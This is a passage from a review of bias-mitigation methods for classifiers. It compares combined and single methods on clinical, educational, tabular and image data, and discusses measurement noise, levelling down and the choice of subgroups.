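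*BiasEdit* (2026) tested several older methods on a version of CelebA in which smiling people are mostly young women and people who are not smiling are mostly older men.

| Method | Worst group | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.9% | 96.6% |
| SoftConn | 51.8% | 96.9% |
| LfF | 51.1% | 62.2% |
| LfF with BE added | 34.8% | 38.2% |

LfF gives more weight to examples that are difficult for a deliberately biased model, and BE is added to make that model more biased. LfF alone raised the worst group's accuracy by 4 points but lowered accuracy on the usual mix by 34 points. With BE added, the classifier was wrong more than half the time on a question with two possible answers. It may have overcorrected and learned to use the shortcuts in reverse, or the training may have failed. SoftConn improved the worst group's accuracy slightly more than LfF did, without lowering accuracy on the usual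 mix, but it still misclassified almost half of that group.

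## Clinical and educational predictors under conditions closer to use

Researchers built UrbanCars with known shortcuts, but a hospital whose risk model works worse for Black patients usually has to guess at the cause. Its records may include few Black patients, doctors may have diagnosed them less consistently, or the signs that predict an illness may differ between groups. The hospital may also use the model on patients from later years or a different place than the patients in the training data.

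*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested one set of mitigation methods, first on artificial patient records with known biases planted in them, then on data from real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke.

### Planted biases and real patients

Their toolkit has twelve methods: three for pre-processing, five for in-processing and four for post-processing. Several also appear in the larger tabular comparison by Ghai and colleagues, such as the prejudice remover. Others work differently:

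- Local massaging changes some labels near the decision boundary so that groups have more equal rates of positive labels.
- Per-group modelling trains a separate classifier for each group.
- A group-balanced ensemble trains several models on samples in which the groups are balanced.
- Multiaccuracy boosting finds groups whose predictions are consistently too high or too low, and corrects them in repeated steps.

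Souligne and colleagues applied these methods to seven types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. They defined groups by race and sex together, so they could measure a gap between Black women and white men, for example.

Most of the artificial datasets had one planted fault, chosen to suit a particular method. For local massaging, the fault was that patients near the decision boundary were mislabelled. For SMOTE, which creates new records by interpolating between existing ones, it was that some groups and outcomes were very rare. The table shows the average change from the baseline. A negative change in the first two rows means a smaller gap.

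| | Artificial data, one method | Artificial data, combination | Patients, one method | Patients, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds difference | −0.018 | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.015 | −0.029 | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| AUC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy, in points | −0.4 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |

On the artificial data, combinations narrowed the gaps almost twice as much as single methods but lost nearly six times as much accuracy. Individual results varied widely, with one combination reducing the equalized odds difference by 0.938 and another increasing it by 0.234. If every method ran on every dataset, combinations may have narrowed the gaps more partly because they were more likely to include the method that suits the planted fault.

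On real patients, the average combination widened the equalized odds difference by 0.163, more than twice as much as the average single method. Only 26% of combinations and 22% of single methods reduced it. Single methods improved demographic parity slightly more often than combinations did (27% against 26%), although Souligne and colleagues argue that combinations were more likely to improve both fairness measures.

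These averages show what a developer could expect from picking a configuration at random. A developer who tests every configuration can keep the best one, although the best of many results tends to overstate how well that configuration works. The contrast between the two parts still matters, because the artificial data had a fault that some method in the toolkit was designed to fix. Nobody knows which faults the patient records have, or whether any of the twelve methods can correct them.

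### The stroke results

The patients came from All of Us, a large American health research programme. The task was to predict whether each would have a stroke within two years.

| | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| States | Wisconsin, Minnesota, Arizona, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas | Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois, Alabama |
| Starting dates | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
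| Black patients | 9% | 28% |
| Had a stroke | 7.1% | 14.8% |

Souligne and colleagues took this set-up from an earlier stroke model. Gao, Mar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used LightGBM, a model similar to XGBoost, with the risk factors from two scores that doctors already use. Its AUC was above 0.80, compared with about 0.70 for those scores. To reduce the racial gap, they tuned the model on a more representative set of patients, changed the tuning criteria, and set separate thresholds for each group. They report that this combination made the model fairer than ordinary cross-validation did.

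The replication's results for LightGBM were less encouraging. The best listed combination, which did not use group thresholds, hardly changed the equalized odds difference. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues corrected for race alone.

| Model | Methods | AUC | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 0.824 | 90.7% | 0.063 |
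| Random forest | Reweighting + ensemble | 0.813 | 90.8% | 0.014 |
| Random forest | Reweighting + ensemble + reject option | 0.813 | 90.8% | 0.018 |
| LightGBM | None | 0.826 | 91.3% | 0.360 |
| LightGBM | Local massaging + per-group models + multiaccuracy boosting | 0.781 | 91.1% | 0.346 |
| Decision tree | None | 0.653 | 86.7% | 1.000 |
| Decision tree | Reweighting + ensemble + reject option | 0.757 | 88.9% | 0.308 |

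The best result came from a random forest with reweighting and a group-balanced ensemble. But the random forest already had by far the smallest gap before any mitigation, and its AUC was almost the same as LightGBM's. A developer using LightGBM would have gained much more by switching to an ordinary random forest than by adding the three methods in the table.

The second method's contribution is unclear because the ensemble alone had the same demographic parity difference as the pair, 0.012, and the published table of single methods omits the equalized odds difference. The test cohort may also have included too few strokes to measure the change reliably. If Black patients had strokes at the average rate, there were only about 50 among Black women and 50 among Black men. Detecting one more stroke in either group would change its true positive rate by two percentage points, so two or three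 patients could account for the fall from 0.063 to 0.014.

Accuracy is not much help here, because predicting "no stroke" for everyone in the test cohort would be right 85.2% of the time. Souligne and colleagues don't specify which patients they used to calculate the accuracies. If they used the test cohort, the best random forest must have identified more than a third of the strokes to reach 90.8%. If they used all 11,160 patients, predicting "no stroke" for everyone would score 91.25%, slightly better than the random forest. The tiny equalized odds difference might then only mean that the model flags hardly anyone, since a model that never predicts a stroke has a difference of zero. The toolkit also calculates F1, which would help to settle this, but the published stroke results include only AUC and accuracy.

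Some of the reported improvements don't match the baselines. For a support vector machine with reweighting and per-group models, the paper lists an equalized odds difference of 0.138, a reduction of 0.362. That implies a baseline of 0.500, but the baseline table gives 0.174 for the support vector machine and 0.500 for XGBoost. Measured from 0.174, the reduction is only 0.036. The paper also lists an AUC gain of 0.238 for logistic regression with local massaging, although AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.748. The averages could also be wrong if they include these errors.

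Even with correct figures, the experiment could not show whether the methods failed because the patients changed. The test cohort differed from the development cohort in states, years, racial mix and stroke rate. Souligne and colleagues report no separate results for held-out patients from the development states. Those results would have shown whether the methods worked on patients from those states but failed elsewhere, or never suited these records.

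### Combinations on other health data

Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, compared single methods with multi-stage combinations on three tasks. A different single method stood out on each:

| Task | Method | Reported improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Adversary | 95% |
| Stroke prediction | Reweighing | 41% |
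| Alzheimer's detection | Reject option | Nearly 50% |

The adversary did this without lowering accuracy. Combinations did not consistently do better than single methods, and in many cases fairness improved but accuracy fell. The percentages are hard to compare across tasks, because a 95% reduction in a small gap may affect fewer patients than a 41% reduction in a large one. *FairHealthGrid* (Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), a companion framework by the same group, also found large differences between three healthcare datasets and no method that worked for all of them.

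A much larger dataset shows more clearly what each method adds. *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI* (Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, 2025) used 376,357 member records from a healthcare organisation in Ireland. The classifier predicted which members would be dissatisfied, so mistakes would affect the quality of service rather than a diagnosis. The researchers divided members into ten groups by race, sex and age, each with at least 9,217 people, and compared nine of them with the tenth, white men aged 65 and over.

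They tried the disparate impact remover, exponentiated gradient and equalized odds post-processing, alone and together. The next table reports disparate impact, where 1 means favourable predictions are equally common across the groups compared. The middle column is the average distance from 1 across the nine groups.

| Methods | Average distance from 1 | Ratio for Asian men aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
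| None | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Equalized odds | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Disparate impact remover + exponentiated gradient | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Exponentiated gradient + equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Exponentiated gradient produced nearly all of the improvement in fairness. Adding equalized odds post-processing barely changed the average, and applying the disparate impact remover beforehand made it worse. With all three methods, the ratio for older Asian men was 0.78, well below the ratio with exponentiated gradient alone. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the full combination did not consistently improve fairness and needs careful calibration.

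Equalized odds post-processing did little to equalize error rates either, which is surprising because it is designed to do so. This is possibly because the researchers treated all nine groups as a single unprivileged group. If the method was fitted that way, it could have matched the combined group's average error rates to those of older white men while leaving large differences among the nine groups.

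Kennedy and colleagues report that the two combinations with exponentiated gradient kept 93% or 94% of the baseline's F1. Narrowing the gaps may have lowered F1 by a different amount, because the fairness and performance figures don't seem to describe the same predictions. In the baseline, older white women and older Asian men have the same recall (46%) and similar accuracy (72% and 75%). Yet in the fairness columns, white women are 1 point behind white men in true positive rate, which is the same measure as recall, and Asian men are 55 points behind.

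### Moving a model to another hospital

Checking whether a bias mitigation method still works at a different hospital requires results from both hospitals. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) made this comparison in *MEDFAIR* for ten mitigation methods and an ordinary baseline. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical image datasets, testing each method separately rather than in combination. For chest X-rays and brain scans, they also tested the trained models on a second dataset from another location or made with a different imaging protocol.

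No method was significantly better than the baseline in overall AUC, AUC for the worst-off group, or the gap between groups, either on familiar data or on the second datasets. Some methods that ranked above the baseline on familiar data ranked below it on the second datasets. The transfer test could easily have missed a modest benefit, though, because it had only two pairs of datasets and one of the brain scan collections had just 110 scans.

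SWAD had the highest average rank for overall and worst-group AUC. It averages versions of a model from different points in training and ignores group membership. Zong and colleagues suggest that it did well because it doesn't assume any particular source of bias. Real medical data can have several faults at once, such as small groups, unreliable labels and shortcuts, while most mitigation methods target only one, which would also be a reason to combine methods.

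A simpler change, to how the final model is chosen, did have a significant effect. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues instead narrowed the versions to those where no group could do better without another doing worse, then chose the one with the highest AUC for the worst-off group. This significantly raised that group's AUC without significantly lowering overall AUC. A mitigation method can therefore look better than it is if researchers choose its settings this way but choose the baseline by overall performance.

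Later studies suggest that a correction works better on new data when it addresses a known cause. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studies models that outline the heart in MRI scans, a different task from classification. Oversampling, which repeats examples from smaller groups, narrowed the performance gap between ethnic groups on internal data but not on external data. Earlier work had traced most of the difference between the groups' scans to areas outside the heart. With cropped images, the model performed better on external data for both groups than the baseline with uncropped images.

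Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, looked at when giving a small group more weight helps. In the simplest version, every patient in a group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{k\,n_g}$$

where n is the number of patients, k the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the group. In the development cohort for the stroke model, each Black patient would count 5.4 times and each white patient 0.55 times. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, this formula ignores the label.

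In simulations, extra weight, oversampling and artificial records only added noise when risk factors worked the same way in both groups. When risk factors worked differently, weighting, oversampling and SMOTE raised AUC for the underrepresented group, while records from a generative neural network helped much less. The share of true cases the model identified improved less consistently than AUC.

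Kumar and Rose then predicted in-hospital deaths among patients with heart failure. They trained some models on records from a Boston hospital and others on Stanford patients from 2016 to 2019, and tested all of them on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. Using the same test patients makes it possible to compare the effect of moving between hospitals with the effect of time passing at one hospital. The effects on fairness depended on the type of classifier and on how closely the test patients resembled the training data.

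Matching patients is another way to separate these effects. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separately measured performance on patients at outside hospitals who resembled those in the development data. Standard testing showed a drop in performance at four hospitals. At three, the drop shrank or disappeared among the matched patients, which suggests that it came mainly from unfamiliar kinds of patient. At the fourth, the drop remained, so something else must have differed. The same approach could show whether a mitigation method fails on all outside patients or only on unfamiliar ones.

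Few developers test their models under conditions close to real use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Twenty-seven studies tested a model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there was lower by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers. None of the 78 tested a mitigation method prospectively, on new patients as they arrived.

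### When a buyer can change only the outputs

Many organisations cannot combine methods from different stages because they do not control the model. Colleges, for instance, buy early warning systems that predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor typically supplies the scores but does not let the college inspect or retrain the model.

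McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested what a college could do to reduce bias in a vendor's model that it can't access or change. They had no access to the vendor's model themselves, so they trained a replica on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and then treated it as a black box. They applied six post-processing methods, one at a time, and tested them on 42,138 other students from the same college. They had no predictions from the real system to compare with the replica's, so the size of the effects may be different in the real system.

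The system can flag a student who would have succeeded, which wastes an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student. It can also miss a struggling student, whom nobody then contacts. The table shows the effects of two of the methods when McConvey and colleagues used them to reduce differences by gender.

| | Before the method (women / men) | Bias scores (women / men) | Group thresholds (women / men) |
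|---|---|---|---|
| All students flagged | 12% / 23% | 4% / 9% | 51% / 52% |
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 3% / 7% | 0.2% / 0.5% | 41% / 37% |
| Struggling students missed | 56% / 41% | 84% / 73% | 12% / 12% |

The bias score method reverses predictions that it estimates are biased. It almost eliminated the gap in wrongly flagged students and narrowed the gap in missed students from about 16 points to 10. But the system missed far more struggling students of both sexes, which is levelling down. A dashboard that tracked only the gaps would show an improvement. McConvey and colleagues call this pattern fairness theatre, in which the measures on the dashboard converge while the mistakes that affect students and advisers persist or get worse.

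Group thresholds flagged nearly equal shares of each group, but they flagged half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. This happened partly because McConvey and colleagues had set the target at 50%. With a target closer to the share originally flagged, the thresholds could have equalized the rates without overwhelming the advisers.

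Another failure came from a setting that specified which group was disadvantaged. Two methods required it, and the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were fewer than domestic students, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods widened that gap to between 20 and 21 percentage points. With one of them, the system missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56%.

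McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lower rate of predicted success. The reject option now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the system missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. The other method changed no predictions. It is also unclear which group a correction should favour, since a prediction of success looks like an advantage but can keep a struggling student from getting help.

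The remaining two methods changed little. Group-specific models altered 23 of the 42,138 predictions when applied to age and none when applied to gender or residency. They did not help the 42 test students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students.

A college can still apply two output corrections in sequence. In a sense every run did so, because McConvey and colleagues had first calibrated the scores separately for domestic and international students. This calibration made the error rates less equal, as theory predicts it can. The system missed 41% of struggling international students and 37% of struggling domestic ones before calibration, and 56% and 44% afterwards. The gap grew from about 4 points to 12.5 before any of the six methods ran.

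The college also may not know whether the vendor has already applied a mitigation method, or when the vendor changes one, so it would have to refit its own correction after every update to avoid overcorrecting.

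## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Many of the improvements reported for combinations are only a few percentage points, and some come from a single split of the data. A gap between groups is also harder to measure than overall accuracy, because it depends heavily on the smaller group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and a classifier truly gives 30% of each group a favourable prediction. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of

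$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1000} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from the 100 people in the minority. If the classifier is right about 85% of everyone, its measured accuracy varies by only 1.1 points.

### Gains that disappear on another split

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) measured this noise in nine experiments, each on a different dataset, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They trained random forests with and without each of three mitigation methods: reweighing, equalized odds post-processing, and their own post-processing method, which flips some predictions to balance accuracy against fairness. They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, which gave 100 train-test splits per experiment.

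In four of the nine experiments, no method reached full equality on the test data. In nearly all the experiments, the results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the corrected model was less fair than the original. A developer who used only one split could have reported either success or failure for the same method on the same data. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

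Some of the failures probably happened for the simpler reason that the methods don't target what was measured. Reweighing targets demographic parity and the equalized odds method targets error rates, but six of the nine experiments measured something else, such as the share of negative predictions that were wrong. The variation in results between splits is a problem whether or not this explanation is right.

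Agrawal and colleagues also derived a formula for the noise. They considered a loss that gives weight λ to prediction errors and 1 − λ to the gap between groups. When someone estimates this loss from a sample, the fairness term contributes a variance proportional to

$$(1-\lambda)^2 \sum_s k_s^2\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\pi_s}$$

π_s is group s's share of the data, σ_s² is the within-group variance of whatever the fairness measure counts, and k_s is how strongly the penalty responds to that group's result. Because the formula divides by π_s, a group that makes up 5% of the data adds ten times as much variance as one that makes up half of it, other things being equal. In a simulation with 20,000 records, the fairness results did become more erratic as one group became rarer.

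The formula assumes a fixed classifier, so it describes only measurement error. Agrawal and colleagues also use it to explain why fairness constraints make the trained classifier itself less stable. This explanation is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

They suggest applying methods at partial strength. If reweighing gives a record a weight of 1.5, for example, half strength gives it 1.25. In 12 of the 27 pairings of experiment and method, a partial correction produced fairer results on new data than the full one. They didn't test combinations, but a developer who applies two methods could reasonably try both at partial strength.

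### The best of sixty

Noise inflates the reported gain more when someone tries many configurations and reports the best. Suppose none of the 60 configurations that Ghai and colleagues tested had any real effect, and each measured change in the gap had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 30 would still appear to narrow the gap. The best would appear to narrow it by about 0.046 on average, because the largest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

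Picking the best result also favors combinations over single methods, because there were 26 pairs to choose from but only nine single methods. With the same noise and no real effects, the best single method would appear to narrow the gap by about 0.030 and the best pair by about 0.040.

The exaggeration would usually be smaller for real configurations, because they share test data and often methods, so their errors are not independent. A developer can remove the exaggeration by choosing the winner on one set of data and measuring its performance on another. Averaging over 25 independent test sets would also reduce the error in the example to 0.004 and the winner's false gain to about 0.009. Repeated splits of one dataset help less, because they reuse the same people.

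### What a loss of accuracy should buy

Even a real improvement in fairness may not be worth much. Anyone can close a gap by making the classifier useless, since a model that rejects everyone treats all groups alike. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, turned this into a benchmark:

1. Train an ordinary model and record its accuracy and its gap between groups.
2. Choose 10% of its predictions at random and replace them with the most common label in the data. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
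3. Plot accuracy against the gap for each of these degraded models and connect the points.
4. Plot the mitigation method on the same chart. If it lowers accuracy, check whether it has a better trade-off than the line.

A method that improves both accuracy and fairness is a "win-win", and one that worsens both is a "lose-lose". If a method reduces accuracy but improves fairness, the trade-off is "good" when the method's point falls on the better side of the line and "poor" when it falls on the other. Fairea scores good trade-offs by the area between the point and the line.

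The results of Rashed and colleagues on Adult show how this works. Their baseline had an accuracy of 0.86 and a demographic parity difference of 0.30. About 75% of the people in the data have low incomes, so replacing a share m of the predictions with "low income" gives, on average,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.86(1-m) + 0.75m, \qquad \text{gap} = 0.30(1-m)$$

Each point of accuracy therefore buys a reduction of about 2.7 points in the gap, with no fairness method at all.

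| Method or pair | Accuracy | Gap | Gap from random replacement at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Grid search | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Correlation remover + group thresholds | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Exponentiated gradient + group thresholds | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

All four methods do better than replacing predictions at random, but grid search does so by only 4 points. Random replacement would achieve most of grid search's apparent success.

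Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied methods and found that accuracy and fairness both got worse in 34% of cases. In another 15%, the trade-off between them was worse than that from randomly replacing some of the model's predictions. So almost half the time, the developer would have done better with no mitigation or with random replacement.

Random replacement is an easy baseline to beat, however, and Cruz and Hardt's comparison with group thresholds is much more demanding. How easy it is also depends on the data. In the Bank Marketing dataset, 87% of clients have the same label, so a classifier with 90% accuracy could remove its whole gap between groups by giving every client that label, and it would lose 3 points of accuracy. That is hard for a real method to beat. Fairea also doesn't work for differences in overall error rates, because giving everyone the same label doesn't equalise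 them.

### Fairway and the comparison of 17 methods

Fairway is a combination designed as a single method. Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, start from the idea that some of the labels in the training data are biased:

1. Split the training data by the protected attribute, for example into men and women, and train a separate model on each group.
2. Run both models on every training record, and delete the record if they disagree.
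3. Train a new model on the remaining data. Tune its settings on validation data for four goals at once: more true positives, fewer false positives, and smaller gaps on two fairness measures.

Step 2 removed between 1.7% and 15.6% of the records in five datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret disagreement between the two models as a sign of a biased label, but the test does not check the label itself. The models could disagree because a feature predicts different outcomes in the two groups, or because one group is small. The heart disease dataset, for example, had only 297 people.

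Deleting records alone narrowed the gaps more than tuning alone did, while tuning preserved performance at least as well. Combining the two usually gave the best results, and on a dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients the combination was best on all four measures.

On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.30 to 0.03, but the overall true positive rate also fell, from 42% to 24%. About 85% of the high earners in these data are men, so the figures imply that the rate fell from roughly 47% to 24% for men and rose from 17% to 21% for women. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the model correctly identified far fewer high-earning men. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, both gaps widened slightly.

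In a much larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested Fairway against 16 other methods or variants on eight tasks, with seven types of model and 50 random splits. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, but this share ranged from 59% for demographic parity to 24% for the gap in overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. By Fairea's criteria, a quarter of the runs were lose-lose, meaning both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

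Fairway had the best trade-off more often than any other method, but only in 30% of scenarios. That is about twice the average for the 17 methods, which was as high as 14% because every method in a tie counted as a winner. Fairway's share ranged from 9% on Adult with race to 66% on COMPAS with race. Reweighing did best on a different measure, achieving a win-win or a good trade-off in 77% of cases.

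Fairway's advantage came mainly from preserving accuracy. Its average rank out of 17 was 2 for accuracy, but 9 or 10 for three of the four fairness measures. Chen and colleagues take its overall success as a reason to develop more combinations. But combining steps is evidently not enough by itself. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records to balance the groups and then deletes records the way Fairway does, yet it had the best trade-off in only 6% of scenarios.

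### Averaging a fair model with an accurate one

The same team also built an ensemble, *MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which trains one model for performance and another for fairness, then averages their probabilities. The performance model is an ordinary one. For the fairness model, they delete some favourable records from the privileged group and some unfavourable ones from the unprivileged group, until both have the same rate of favourable labels. The relative sizes of the groups stay the same.

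In a made-up example, an employer accepted 60 of 100 men and 20 of 50 women. MAAT would delete 20 of the accepted men and 10 of the rejected women. That leaves 40 of 80 men and 20 of 40 women accepted, so both rates are 50%, and there are still twice as many men as women. If the performance model then gives a woman a probability of 0.4 and the fairness model gives her 0.7, the average is 0.55 and she gets the job, so averaging is in effect a partial correction.

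MAAT achieved a win-win or a good trade-off in 92.2% of runs over seven tasks, compared with 80.0% for reweighing. The paper gives two different figures for Fairway, 69.8% and 61.7%. MAAT also significantly reduced performance in 44.8% of scenarios, so a trade-off that counts as good under Fairea can still reduce performance.

The averaging seems to explain only a small part of this result. When Chen and colleagues replaced their fairness model with one trained by reweighing, the share was 84.0%, 4 points above reweighing alone. The gain was about 4 points with Fairway and 2 with Fair-SMOTE. MAAT's larger lead therefore probably depends on which records it deletes.

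### A well-tuned baseline

A mitigation method can also look good because the baseline is poor. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, spent more than 10,000 GPU hours tuning ordinary image classifiers and 13 other training methods on seven datasets. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, requires that a method do no harm, meaning that its expected loss is no higher than the baseline's for any group:

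$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{baseline}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

The baseline is also chosen with fairness in mind. It is the ordinary model whose accuracies, taken together, come closest to the best that any ordinary model reached for each group. Suppose these best figures are 90% and 86% for two groups. A model with 88% and 85% is closer to them than one with 90% and 82%, so it becomes the baseline, although its average is only half a point higher.

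For each mitigation method, the first choice is the version with the smallest gap between the groups among those that improve results for both. If there are none, the next choice is a version that helps the worse-off group at the other's expense. If every remaining version harms both groups, the choice is the one closest to the baseline. Versions are chosen on validation data and then checked on test data. The next table shows how many datasets fell into each category on the test data.

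| Method | Both groups better | Only worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All except RandAugment | 22 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

FSCL trains the network to represent images with the same label similarly across groups, DFR retrains the final layer on balanced data, and GapReg directly penalises the gap between groups. The twelve methods other than RandAugment improved both groups in only 22 of 83 tests (one method couldn't be run on one dataset). Moving each group's accuracy up or down at random would have done about as well.

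DFR is an example of the risk in selecting the methods that perform best. It improved both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data, but on only two when measured on the test data.

RandAugment, which applies several random edits such as rotations and colour changes to each training image, wasn't designed to reduce bias. It raised overall accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets, by between 0.15 and 1.6 points. Tan and colleagues say that it also consistently improves parity, but in their own results the gap in accuracy or AUC narrowed on only two datasets. On FairFace, a set of portraits, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%, but the gap between men and women grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points because the group with higher accuracy gained more. RandAugment passes the no-harm test, but someone who mainly wants equal results might still need another method.

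The benchmark is also a reason for caution about experiments with artificial shortcuts. Waterbirds, one of its seven datasets, has birds on misleading backgrounds and no people. Ten of the 13 methods raised accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with two on CelebA, where the groups were men and women. Tan and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may be easier to correct than differences between social groups.

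### Levelling down

The no-harm rule is one response to a broader objection, made by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, that a fairness measure can improve even when no one benefits. Suppose a medical classifier misses 10% of cases in one group and 20% in another. A developer could make the rates equal at 10%, 20% or 40%, and the gap would be zero each time. Only the first would help anyone, and the third would leave both groups worse off.

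The reported losses may not be real, because a fairer model can appear to make mistakes when the recorded labels reflect past injustice. Chakraborty and colleagues make a version of this argument when they warn against trusting the original labels. This could explain some of the group-level losses that Ghai and colleagues found on census and credit data. The argument is much less convincing when the label records a stroke or another event that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although hospitals may record even these events less reliably for some groups.

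The argument that a loss of accuracy corrects past injustice also needs evidence about the labels, because a developer could otherwise use it to excuse any loss. An independent check on a sample of cases, such as a second set of labels, would show whether the classifier's new "mistakes" are closer to the truth than the original labels.

How often levelling down happens seems to depend on the type of data. In the image tests by Tan and colleagues, the methods other than RandAugment made both groups worse in 39 of 83 cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 32 tabular tasks, with 20 random splits each, and found a different pattern. The privileged group's share of favourable predictions fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's share rose in 64% and fell in 3%.

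The next table shows average true positive rates followed by false positive rates.

| Method | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% / 33.4% | 60.5% / 22.9% |
| Reweighing | 64.6% / 29.1% | 66.1% / 26.7% |
| Equalized odds | 66.0% / 32.3% | 63.1% / 28.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 66.9% / 29.9% | 68.7% / 27.9% |
| MAAT | 66.0% / 31.5% | 64.0% / 26.4% |

With Fair-SMOTE, the unprivileged group's true positive rate rose by 8.2 points, while the privileged group's fell by only 3.5. Chen and colleagues' description of a zero-sum trade-off, in which one group gains what the other loses, is therefore a little too strong. The pattern looks more like a stricter threshold for the privileged group and a more lenient one for the unprivileged group. The classifier then makes fewer false positives but more false negatives for the privileged group, and the reverse for the unprivileged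 group. Chen and colleagues mostly count the extra false positives as a benefit, which would be wrong if they were loans that people can't repay.

Another experiment applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. The privileged group kept its original predictions, the unprivileged group still benefited, and overall accuracy and F1 were about the same as when everyone got the correction. The overall share of favourable predictions was 0.01 higher on average. However, the approach requires knowing each person's group, and it doesn't suit decisions with a fixed number of places.

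### When the groups hide the cause

None of these tests checks whether the groups were the right ones to use. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sensible method can fail when it is applied to the wrong groups. It describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help, because the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these appeared at different rates in images of men and women. When other researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the difference between the sexes disappeared.

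Alloula and colleagues built a similar problem into four datasets of digits, X-rays, portraits and online comments. A shortcut gave the right label for 95% of the training examples in one group and 80% in the other. A model that relied entirely on the shortcut would therefore appear 15 points more accurate for the first group. In the unbiased test data, the shortcut was right half the time in both groups.

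Resampling to balance the two groups changes nothing, because they are already the same size and have the same mix of labels. The shortcut still gives the right label for 87.5% of the training data. Balancing the four combinations of shortcut and label instead lowers that to 50%. This makes the shortcut much less useful to the model, which should also narrow the gap between the original groups.

Alloula and colleagues tested four mitigation methods with up to 15 ways of grouping the data, including random groups and groups with some wrong labels. Compared with ordinary training without mitigation, some groupings gave large improvements and others did substantially worse. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each grouping allows the reweighted training data to match the unbiased test data. A gap in results between men and women is therefore a good reason to investigate,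 but it doesn't show that sex is the right variable to correct for.

Adding a second method won't fix this if it uses the same groups as the first. A developer who reweighs the training data by sex and then trains with a penalty on the gap between the sexes still hasn't corrected for the chest drains.

### What a sound test would report

To trust a reported gain, readers first need results for each method alone, tuned as carefully as the combination. The best pair that Rashed and colleagues tested, for example, looks impressive next to the baseline but barely improves on exponentiated gradient alone. The ordinary model needs the same tuning, or the comparison will favor the combination because more effort went into tuning it.

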